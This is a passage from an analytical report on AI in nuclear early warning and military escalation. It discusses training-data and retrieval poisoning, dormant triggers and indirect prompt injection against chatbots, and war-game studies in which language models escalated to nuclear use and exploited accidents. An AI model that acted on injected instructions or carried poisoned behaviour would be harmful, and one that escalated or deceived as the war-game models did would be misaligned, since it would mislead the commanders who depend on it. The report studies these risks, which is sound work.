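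Ordinary reliability figures do not include this danger, because they measure how often two sensors fail together by accident, not how often someone deliberately deceives both. Suppose the sensors' accidental errors are independent, but there is a one-in-a-million chance each day that somebody deceives both. This has the same effect as the overlap in the table, so a double alarm in a quiet period is real only about 49% of the time. Officers who considered only accidental errors would believe the figure was 99%.

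In 1979 and 1980, the false data entered downstream of the sensors, so officers could bypass it by using the direct feeds. But according to Hart and Goldwater, only the satellites and the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data to all four major command posts, while the other sensors reported only to NORAD. The other command posts had to trust NORAD's processing of the data from those sensors.

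### What AI could improve

AI is attractive mainly because it could reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape, altitude and other features to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Software could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches.

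Better software could help considerably. If it cut the false-alarm rate in the example tenfold, to one day in 100,000, a single alarm in a quiet period would be real about 9% of the time instead of 1%. Crews would also waste less effort on harmless signals, which led to 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980.

AI might also speed up comparing data from different sensors. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced plans for software to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. If such software had taken one minute to reach the verdict that took almost six in 1979, leaders would have gained nearly five minutes, which is a long time if, as Gates wrote, a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The extra time reduces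 the danger only if leaders use it to check the warning rather than to respond sooner.

Agahi, citing Puscas's study for the United Nations, suggests that AI could also check the warning system for faults by detecting unusual sensor readings and warning operators that a sensor is broken.

The four historical cases suggest where these tools would help most. A better classifier might have recognised the sunlit clouds of 1983. In 1979, a simple rule would have been enough to flag a display full of missiles that no sensor had detected, and in 1980 ordinary error checks solved the problem. In 1995, software that analysed speed and altitude might have confirmed the alarm, because the object really was a large rocket. To recognise the alarm as false, it would have needed Norway's notice of the launch, which the operators apparently lacked too.

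### Why AI could make a false warning more convincing

Developers have plenty of data on missile launches, including tests and the Iraqi missiles that American satellites detected in the 1991 Gulf War. But no warning system has observed a nuclear attack, so a model would have to learn what one looks like from simulations. Its false-alarm rate is also difficult to verify. If a trial produces no false alarms, developers can be 95% confident only that the daily rate is below about 3 divided by the number of days in the trial. To confirm a daily rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years. Replaying old recordings would be faster, but it tests only situations that have already occurred.

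Using simulated attacks to train and test AI would create another risk, because it would require large amounts of realistic false attack data. Similar data reached NORAD's live display in 1979. Developers would have to keep the simulation data well away from working systems, and an intruder who stole it would have a ready-made attack scenario.

AI may also make errors harder to recognise. The twos that appeared on screens in 1980 made little sense, and investigators could trace them to one part of the equipment. A neural network's mistake can look like an ordinary missile track, and its cause may be spread across millions of parameters. If the crew sees only the network's conclusion, they cannot compare the warning with the sensors' own data, as officers did in 1979.

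Manipulation is a further concern, although none of the attacks on radar-image classifiers described earlier tested a missile-warning system. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that errors from flawed models or deliberate interference could spread through connected systems. Software that merges satellite and radar data is a particular risk, because a single fault in it could affect the data from two otherwise independent sensors. The command posts would need to keep their direct feeds so that officers could still check each sensor separately.

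Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries most about false confidence, because the stress of a crisis could strengthen leaders' automation bias. Agahi makes a similar point, citing a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat. Its assessment could still influence decisions while leaving out important uncertainties. A similar problem arose in 1995, when a real launch was detected without the context needed to judge it.

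Better performance could add to this confidence. Soviet officers doubted their alarms partly because they knew the equipment was unreliable, and Podvig lists this unreliability among the factors that reduced the danger. If AI made accidental false alarms ten times rarer on two independent sensors, a double alarm in a quiet period would appear to the crew 99.99% likely to be real, up from 99%, but they would be no better at recognising manipulation. If there is still a one-in-a-million daily chance that someone deceives both sensors, the correct probability remains about 50%.

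By this calculation, a low false-alarm rate in normal use is poor evidence of how much to trust an alarm that somebody may have caused. That does not justify keeping bad software to make crews suspicious, because an unreliable system may also lead them to dismiss a real attack, and it gives an adversary more accidental errors to hide among.

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but that its use in neighbouring systems was "all but certain". The boundary between the two is hard to draw, because software that removes false missile tracks would affect what leaders see without breaking the 2024 agreement between the United States and China that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons.

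## A chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

Software can also mislead commanders without being connected to a radar or a missile. In spring 2026, during the US-Iran war, the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, that the claim was false and had come from a chatbot.

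A chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training makes its answers fluent but does not guarantee that they are true. A false statement stated as fact in a model's output is often called a hallucination.

### What CNN's sources described

The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, the kind officers are used to trusting, and sent it out. Just before the planned operation, officials checked the basis of the report, found the mistake and called the operation off.

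All of CNN's sources are anonymous, and some parts of the story have more support than others:

| Claim | Sources CNN gives |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
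| A chatbot misidentified the cargo, and officials discovered this just before the operation | Number not stated |
| The analyst used AI a second time to write the report | Number not stated |

The planned interception is therefore better supported than the chatbot's exact role. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). These first reports contained no official confirmation or denial.

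Four days after the story appeared, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senior Democratic senators had asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. Their letter relies on public reports, so it does not independently confirm what happened.

CNN described an error and gave no sign that anyone had manipulated the chatbot or its data. People made every decision that followed. An analyst circulated the finding, and commanders chose to prepare an armed boarding. The episode supports the second link of the chain, if that link is widened to include language models, and part of the third, because the military prepared to use force but did not use it. It provides no evidence about deliberate interference or how China would have responded.

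The case shows how far a false finding can spread before anyone examines its basis. Radar could not reveal a mistake about cargo, so officials had to check the documents behind the claim or inspect the containers. Inspecting them by force might itself have caused a crisis.

### Corrupting what a chatbot reads

An attacker could try to cause such an error by corrupting the text a model learns from. Developers train models on vast collections of web pages that nobody has read in full, and an attacker can publish pages hoping that developers will collect them.

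In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models of every size they tested to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Larger models had long been assumed to be harder to poison, because an attacker's documents would make up a smaller share of their training data. The largest model in the study learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so it would have needed more than 5,000 poisoned documents if the attack had required a fixed share of the data. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

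Gibberish would not provoke anyone, however, and the experiment did not test whether so few documents could make a model produce a believable false claim about a ship. The largest model tested was also small by 2026 standards. The result mainly shows that a large volume of training data is poor protection.

An attacker can also target the documents that a chatbot looks up while answering. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and adds the best matches to the model's input. An attacker can poison that collection without influencing the model's training, and the false text can take effect as soon as the system indexes it.

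Wei Zou and colleagues tested this in *PoisonedRAG* (2025). For each question they chose a wrong answer, wrote five texts supporting it and added them to a collection of millions. The models gave the chosen answer about 90% of the time. The system normally retrieved five passages per question, so the false texts could fill all five places and seem to confirm one another. Treating them as independent evidence is the same common-cause error as counting several copies of one false ship position as separate sightings.

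This experiment is closer to the ship episode because the attacker chooses the false answer. But the researchers knew the questions in advance and could put their texts into the collection. A provocateur might have only a 10% chance of getting false documents into a collection that an analyst's chatbot searches. Even if those documents then produced the wanted answer 90% of the time, the overall chance of getting that answer would be 9%, and the analyst would still have to believe the answer.

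Retrieved documents can also contain hidden instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. A model receives the user's question and the retrieved text together, and it cannot always distinguish material to analyse from commands to follow. A line in a web page or manifest, perhaps invisible to human readers, could therefore instruct the model to leave out a doubt or reach a particular conclusion.

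Developers train models to ignore such lines and add filters to catch them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against hidden instructions and requests designed to make a model break its rules. They defeated most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original tests had mostly found rates near zero. As with the defences for image classifiers, the original tests had used attacks that were too weak. But the researchers could adjust their attacks after seeing how each defence responded, which an outsider could hardly do against a chatbot on a classified network. Newer models may also resist such attacks better.

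An adversary might not need any of these methods, because a forged manifest could deceive the analyst as well as the chatbot, just as a good decoy deceives both a radar crew and its software. Intelligence services forged documents long before chatbots existed. AI adds the chance that a weak forgery, which an experienced analyst would have rejected on sight, ends up in a polished summary with nothing to distinguish it from the other material.

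### Poisoning without breaking in

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues chiefly that an adversary can influence a classified model without breaching a classified network. Defence and intelligence agencies often adapt public models for their own use, so corruption in a widely used dataset or model can reach them through ordinary work. The attacker does not need to know which agencies will be affected.

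People and models may also rely on the same corrupted sources. An analyst who doubts a chatbot's answer might check it on Wikipedia, which may be where the answer came from. If so, the check would confirm a false answer. The secret signals in the ship episode could in principle have provided independent evidence, but only if the analyst could see which parts of the answer came from them. When a chatbot blends public and secret material, an analyst can end up trusting a claim from an unreliable web page as much as an intercepted message.

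Hershkovitz adds that poisoning can stay dormant until a particular input or situation triggers it. The trigger could be an interference pattern that occurs only in wartime, so peacetime tests would not reveal the poisoning. When the model failed, it could look like an ordinary malfunction. This would suit a provocateur waiting for a crisis, but it would require considerable foresight, because the poisoned behaviour would have to survive later training and fit a crisis that the attacker could not predict in detail.

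The memorandum calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", which is true of AI in general. Its four main examples are weaker evidence about military escalation, because none involved a poisoned model that led a military to prepare an attack. Internet users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages in 2016, and the Russia-linked Pravda network has placed manipulated content in sources that models may use. The other two examples concern the vulnerability of web datasets and a study of doses of the drug warfarin.

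Hershkovitz thinks suspicion alone can do damage, because leaders who fear poisoning may slow their decisions, overrule their software or abandon it. That would be a loss if the warning were true. But slower decisions would have helped with a claim like the one about the Chinese ship. Interceptor crews may have only seconds to act, but a cargo ship takes days to reach port, so a few hours of doubt would have done little harm.

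### How a chatbot differs from a radar classifier

An attacker can mislead a language model with an ordinary document, posted on a website until somebody's software collects it. The obstacles of distance and viewing angle that RAND found in its field test therefore do not apply. The attacker must instead get the document to the intended system when someone asks a relevant question.

A classifier might give an officer a category and a number, such as "missile, 0.83", but no argument. A chatbot can write several paragraphs that name the suspicious material, explain its use and connect it to other intelligence, so its answer looks as if someone has weighed the evidence. But the explanation may be no more reliable than the conclusion, because the model generates both in the same way, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

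Written reasons can also make an error easier to find. If the answer cites a line in a manifest, an officer can read that line, whereas nobody can usefully inspect millions of parameters in an image classifier during an alert. This helps only if the final report includes the citations and someone opens the documents.

A language model also has no reliable equivalent of the classifier's score. It assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, but these measure how likely a wording is, not how likely a ship is to be carrying nuclear parts. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of a wording is closely related to the probability that the answer is correct. Even there, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after initial training but much less well after the later training that made it a better assistant. A user can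 ask a chatbot how certain it is, but it generates that reply in the same way as its other text, so the reply is not a reliable measure either.

Without a dependable probability to compare with an alarm threshold, recipients of an intelligence report have to judge from its wording whether the claim is strong enough to act on. Human analysts often state whether their confidence is low, moderate or high. A chatbot that has learned the format of such reports can produce the same phrases without anyone having judged how much confidence the claim deserves.

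Classifiers' scores can also be badly misleading, so the difference is partly one of degree. But engineers can test a classifier on thousands of labelled tracks to measure how often a score of 0.83 is right. Intelligence questions are too varied to test a chatbot the same way, since its record on shipping schedules is a poor guide to how well it recognises weapons parts in a manifest.

### Human errors and the check that worked

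False intelligence caused incidents between the United States and China before chatbots existed. In 1993, the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks. China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found no such chemicals. In 1999, American intelligence officers identified the wrong building in Belgrade, and a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy, killing three people. China protested and suspended some talks but did not use force.

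These cases are a good reason to doubt one anonymous source's judgement that the 2026 episode "almost started a war". Boarding a ship by mistake would probably have done less harm than bombing an embassy. The risk was still considerable, because Chinese sailors or American troops could have died during an armed boarding, in the middle of another war.

Officials also caught the error in time, so The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* argues that it was "merely a misuse of resources". The magazine notes that companies using AI hold the person who delivers the work accountable for it. By that standard, the main failure was the analyst's, and a careful colleague using the same chatbot would have checked its answer against the manifest.

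Officials checked the basis of the claim only after it had circulated and preparations were under way, and CNN does not explain what made them check. If a routine review caught the error, the system worked, though with little time to spare, but if it was caught only because one officer happened to be curious, the next false report may go undetected.

Another case from the same war suggests that such checks do fail. The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, apparently about the same strike, reported that the military had missed a note identifying one target as a school. Shanahan, the retired general who warned of false confidence in nuclear warnings, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Outdated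 data can also mislead people who aren't using AI, so the case is stronger evidence of poor checking than of a weakness specific to the software.

AI could still make human error more frequent. One of CNN's sources said the ship episode was not the only hallucination in intelligence work, and another said "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Several said young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools uncritically, a form of automation bias. The agencies had known of the problem for years. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the agencies thought the technology should be treated like a "crazy, drunk friend".

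The scale of use matters because even good reviewers miss some errors. Under its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to give AI models to its three million military and civilian personnel. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1% of them each ask one question a day about a possible threat, and one answer in 10,000 contains an alarming falsehood. That would produce three false alarms a day, and reviewers who caught 99% of them would still let one through about every month. A single successful check tells us little about how often such checks would fail.

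Human analysts tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion often helps, but two analysts who put the same question to the same model may both repeat its error. According to Lillis and Cohen, different parts of the US government use different tools and have no common standard for verifying the output. The variety offers some protection against a shared error, but it also means that an officer who receives a finished report may not know which model contributed to it or whether anyone checked the answer.

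## Chain reactions between automated systems: market crashes, war games and models

The false report about the Chinese ship passed from a chatbot to people, who eventually stopped it. When automated systems react to one another, an error can set off a series of reactions before anyone has examined the first. There is no public record of such an accident between armed forces. Stock markets have had several, and regulators reconstructed the best-known one almost second by second.

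### The market crash of 6 May 2010

American share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day over worries about European debt when they dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at one stage and that about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. The market recovered most of the loss by the end of the day, and the Dow closed down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

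In the official explanation, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the US futures regulator (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission trace the crash to one large sale. An investment firm wanted to protect itself against falling share prices by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The firm used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

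This rule created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next, and if 100,000 changed hands, it would sell 9,000. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The official report gives this sequence, in New York time:

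- 2:32 p.m.: The program started selling.
- 2:41 to 2:45: The price of the E-Mini fell by about 5%.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: High-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and others, yet ended up holding only about 200 more than before.
- 2:45:28: The exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied and then began to recover.
- Until about 3:00: The trouble continued in individual shares, because many firms' software had stopped trading when prices moved too far. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at such extreme prices.

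Late data may have made matters worse. ForexLive (2010) reported that for more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's price quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more. Any program that relied on these quotes was reacting to outdated prices.

The single sale may not fully explain the crash, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts when the price turned. EFF, an American digital-rights group, also blames a trader, Navinder Sarao, whom US authorities charged in 2015 with placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them. Regulators call this spoofing too, because the orders give a false impression of how many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems can amplify one another's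 actions, but only weak evidence that someone can make them do so on purpose.

### One false message in April 2013

A smaller crash three years later did begin with a deliberate falsehood. At about 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, to announce that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by more than 140 points, or about 1%, within roughly two minutes. The companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value. Journalists at the White House could see that nothing had happened, the agency disowned the message, and prices recovered within minutes.

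The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility, and US prosecutors charged suspected members in 2016. Regulators published no reconstruction comparable to the one for the 2010 crash, so it is unclear how much of the selling was automatic. Many commentators blamed programs that scan the news for words such as "explosion". Other programs may have sold only because the price was falling, and some sellers were certainly people.

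The hackers created a common-cause error by corrupting a source that many traders and programs trusted, so they needed no access to any trading system. But the reaction faded as soon as better information arrived, and there is no evidence that the hackers could have kept prices down for an hour.

### The argument for a "flash war"

Danks, the philosopher who doubted that people could review all surveillance data, asked in IEEE Spectrum whether unexpected interactions like those in the markets could also destabilise military systems. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, popularised the comparison in the 2018 book *Army of None*. Scharre calls the result a "flash war", in which software on both sides escalates faster than people can intervene.

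Escalation might begin when a patrol drone over a disputed sea flies closer to a rival's drone to identify it. The second drone's software classifies the approach as an attack and jams the first drone's radio. A nearby ship's software classifies the jamming as a hostile act and fires. Every program has followed its rules, and neither side could have discovered the problem in advance, because neither would let the other test its secret software.

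EFF considers such interactions the greatest risk in military uses of AI. It points out that financial and communications networks can usually recover from a cascade of failures, but systems that select targets may not. No one can reverse a missile strike the way exchanges could cancel the absurd trades of 2010.

The comparison has several weaknesses, however. More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-Mini on the day of the crash, and in the worst 14 seconds high-frequency traders exchanged almost 2,000 contracts a second. Two navies might have a few dozen ships and aircraft within range of each other, and each missile takes seconds or minutes to arrive. Trading programs also share an input, the price, which every sale changes directly, whereas a military system must detect the other side's action through its own sensors and interpret it.

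Owners of trading programs authorise them in advance to trade on their own, whereas most armed forces still expect a person to approve an attack. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of war games by the Washington research institute CSIS, objects that claims about flash wars are untested and rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. It adds that better information can also reduce tension in a crisis.

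Still, some military systems do react as fast as markets. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, argues that in cyber defence and electronic warfare, waiting for a human decision would cause critical delays, so defenders will have to let software react alone. It also counts missile defence among these fast systems, but thinks purely defensive systems carry less risk. The market comparison is therefore most convincing for hacking, jamming and close-range defence, and much less convincing for a decision to bomb another country.

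### A simple model of a chain reaction

A small model can show what separates a brief flurry of responses from a runaway chain. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *R* be the average number of further responses that each response sets off:

*R* = number of systems watching × chance of misreading the response as an attack × chance of answering it

The first response leads to *R* others on average, these lead to *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first response, is:

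1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

If *R* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit.

| Systems watching | Chance of misreading | Chance of answering | *R* | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 1.2 | No limit |
| 3 | 80% | 25% | 0.6 | 2.5 |

In the third row, a modest check by officers stops half of the answers from the second row. *R* falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the chain soon dies out, even though the systems misread as much as before.

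A chain can die out even when *R* is above 1. In the second row, each of the three systems has a 40% chance of responding (0.8 × 0.5), so there is a 22% chance that none of them reacts to the first response (0.6³). Overall, about 56% of such chains die out on their own. The average has no limit because the other 44% keep growing.

If only one system on the other side reacts to each response, *R* cannot exceed 1, however sensitive that system is. A runaway chain reaction requires several systems to react to the same act, as thousands of trading accounts could in 2010. This becomes more plausible if armed forces deploy large numbers of drones that respond independently.

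The model's most important omission is how long each round takes. With an *R* of 1.2, there would be about 32 responses on average by the tenth round. If each round takes ten minutes, leaders have more than an hour and a half to reduce *R* by telephoning the other side and ordering units to hold fire. If each round takes one second, they have too little time to do either. *R* would probably also rise once people had died, and fall if the two sides were running out of weapons or had achieved their aims.

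Nobody has measured *R* for real armed forces. The Israeli and Syrian false alarms of 2018 led to no armed response from the other side, which is consistent with a low *R*, but neither confrontation involved two sides with large automated forces.

### War games with people

Researchers have no record of a war between automated forces, so they use war games, in which players make decisions for the two sides in an invented crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes one in which China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia, and both sides had many autonomous systems.

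The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the war game move by move. Japan and the United States held an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which the American players could not understand. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at their fleet, which withdrew with some casualties, and the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

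One of RAND's main findings is that the speed of autonomous systems can cause inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. The Chinese side may have thought that attacking unmanned craft carried little risk because nobody would die, but its opponents responded by killing a crew. RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. This is plausible, but one game is not enough to establish it.

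The study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) was closer to an experiment. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played leaders of an imaginary nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's military AI was. The rival's moves were fixed in advance and escalated steadily from a crisis to limited strikes, then to attacks on early-warning radars and intelligence satellites.

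In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military moves. This evidence is too weak to support CSIS's conclusion that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own". With roughly 15 players in each group, the share choosing a given option would usually have to differ by about 50 percentage points for the test to detect it. The game also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI, and did not include software that misread a signal or fired a weapon.

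In their discussions, players who did not know the rival's capabilities wanted more direct contact with its leaders. Players in the other group worried that the rival's warning software might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. They still wanted the flights, and expected talks with the rival to reduce the danger.

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes a closed workshop held in Washington by the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Policy specialists and academics considered a scenario in which a swarm of AI-guided drones makes a fast, deadly attack on the Baltic region. They had to rank seven possible responses by how far each would escalate the conflict. Most favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare first. Missiles and other conventional weapons, cyberattacks, and lasers or microwaves came next, while economic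 sanctions seemed too slow. The participants agreed that it would be unacceptable to disable the drones' electronics with a nuclear explosion over NATO territory.

Kunertova concludes that the target, the damage and the number of casualties determine how far a conflict escalates, and that the use of AI matters little in itself. Kunertova also warns that the speed and opacity of AI make accidents and misjudgements more likely, and that foreign interference may be hard to tell from a system failure. These are expert opinions about a real attack, whereas a falsely detected attack would itself cause no damage or casualties, so by this reasoning the danger would depend on what the defenders hit in response.

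### War games with language models

Since 2024, researchers have also let language models play the leaders in war games. The results matter because officers might ask such models for advice in a crisis, as the analyst in the ship episode asked one for intelligence.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in war games between eight imaginary nations, with the same model controlling all eight in each game. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran ten games per model from each of three starting situations. Escalation increased early in the games for all five models, sometimes in sudden jumps, even when the game began without a conflict.

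Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered one, and in the neutral scenario they made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The figure was 7% for a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to be safer and better at following instructions. Developers have long since replaced all of these models. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

Newer models used nuclear weapons much more often in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between pairs of imaginary nuclear superpowers, played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

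| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's game included accidents, which makes it unusually relevant to triggered escalation. The software occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew it was an accident, just as a neighbouring state sees a missile launch but not the false alarm behind it. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times after an accident turned a smaller step into the largest one. But it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other, so the accidents completed an escalation that was well under way.

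The models sometimes tried to exploit these accidents. After one of its own accidents, Gemini predicted that the opponent would now think it more willing to take risks, and planned to use that impression to keep territory. Threats also tended to backfire, and the opponent backed down after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats or attacks. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender.

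GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that much of the escalation in such results comes from the goals written into the game. In their game, two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. War broke out only when League and Dawson instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and let the models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's game mattered.

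The largest test covered single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios by international-relations experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

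The same question often produced different answers, and all five runs matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. Answers can be fairly consistent and still produce a figure this low, because a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. Even so, an officer who asks once cannot know whether the answer is typical. Answers also varied by country, and seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

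Language can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine-round history of a conflict over an imaginary resource and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### How far to trust a simulated war

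A war game can reveal a route to war that its designers had not considered, such as the step from sinking unmanned ships to killing a submarine's crew, but it cannot show how likely that route is. Payne decided how often accidents would happen, so the figure of 86% is not evidence about accidents in real crises. Human players also know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that games push them towards action.

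Running a game more times does not remove a bias that all the runs share. In League and Dawson's simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, the models sent France into Russia in 1812 whatever the situation in the game, apparently repeating history instead of reasoning about the position. A model trained on a great deal of writing about Cold War strategy may repeat that strategy in the same way.

Comparing language models with people helps, but there is no real nuclear war to judge either against. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave 107 national-security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the result as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models "can be", and that their answers changed with the scenario.

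Comparisons within a game are more reliable than its overall rates of violence. If the same model fires more often with a deadline than without one, and everything else is equal, the deadline is probably the cause. None of these games isolated the effect of a false detection. An experiment could do so by giving half the players a false missile track at the same moment in an otherwise identical crisis, and comparing how often each half fired and how the other side reacted.

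### Provocation by a third party

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a third country might trick or drag the two superpowers into fighting each other. They called this a catalytic war. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, revived the idea in a 2021 article on AI and autonomy.

Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, describe two invented scenarios in which manipulated data could trigger escalation. In one, a state hires hackers to fake a recording of a rival's commanders planning a surprise attack on another country. The hackers slip the recording into that country's AI-supported intelligence system. The deceived country's government prepares to strike first, and the rival retaliates. In the other, a state tricks its enemy's target-recognition software into identifying an airliner as a military aircraft, and the human supervisors do not notice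 in time.

Alice Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, a research group on security policy, argues that armed groups and states with few resources could deceive military AI because breaching it takes relatively little expertise. That may be true of crude disruption, but it is less convincing for provocation. The attacker would have to produce a believable threat at the right moment, keep it believable while officers check it, and make the victim blame the wrong country instead of suspecting a malfunction or a third party.

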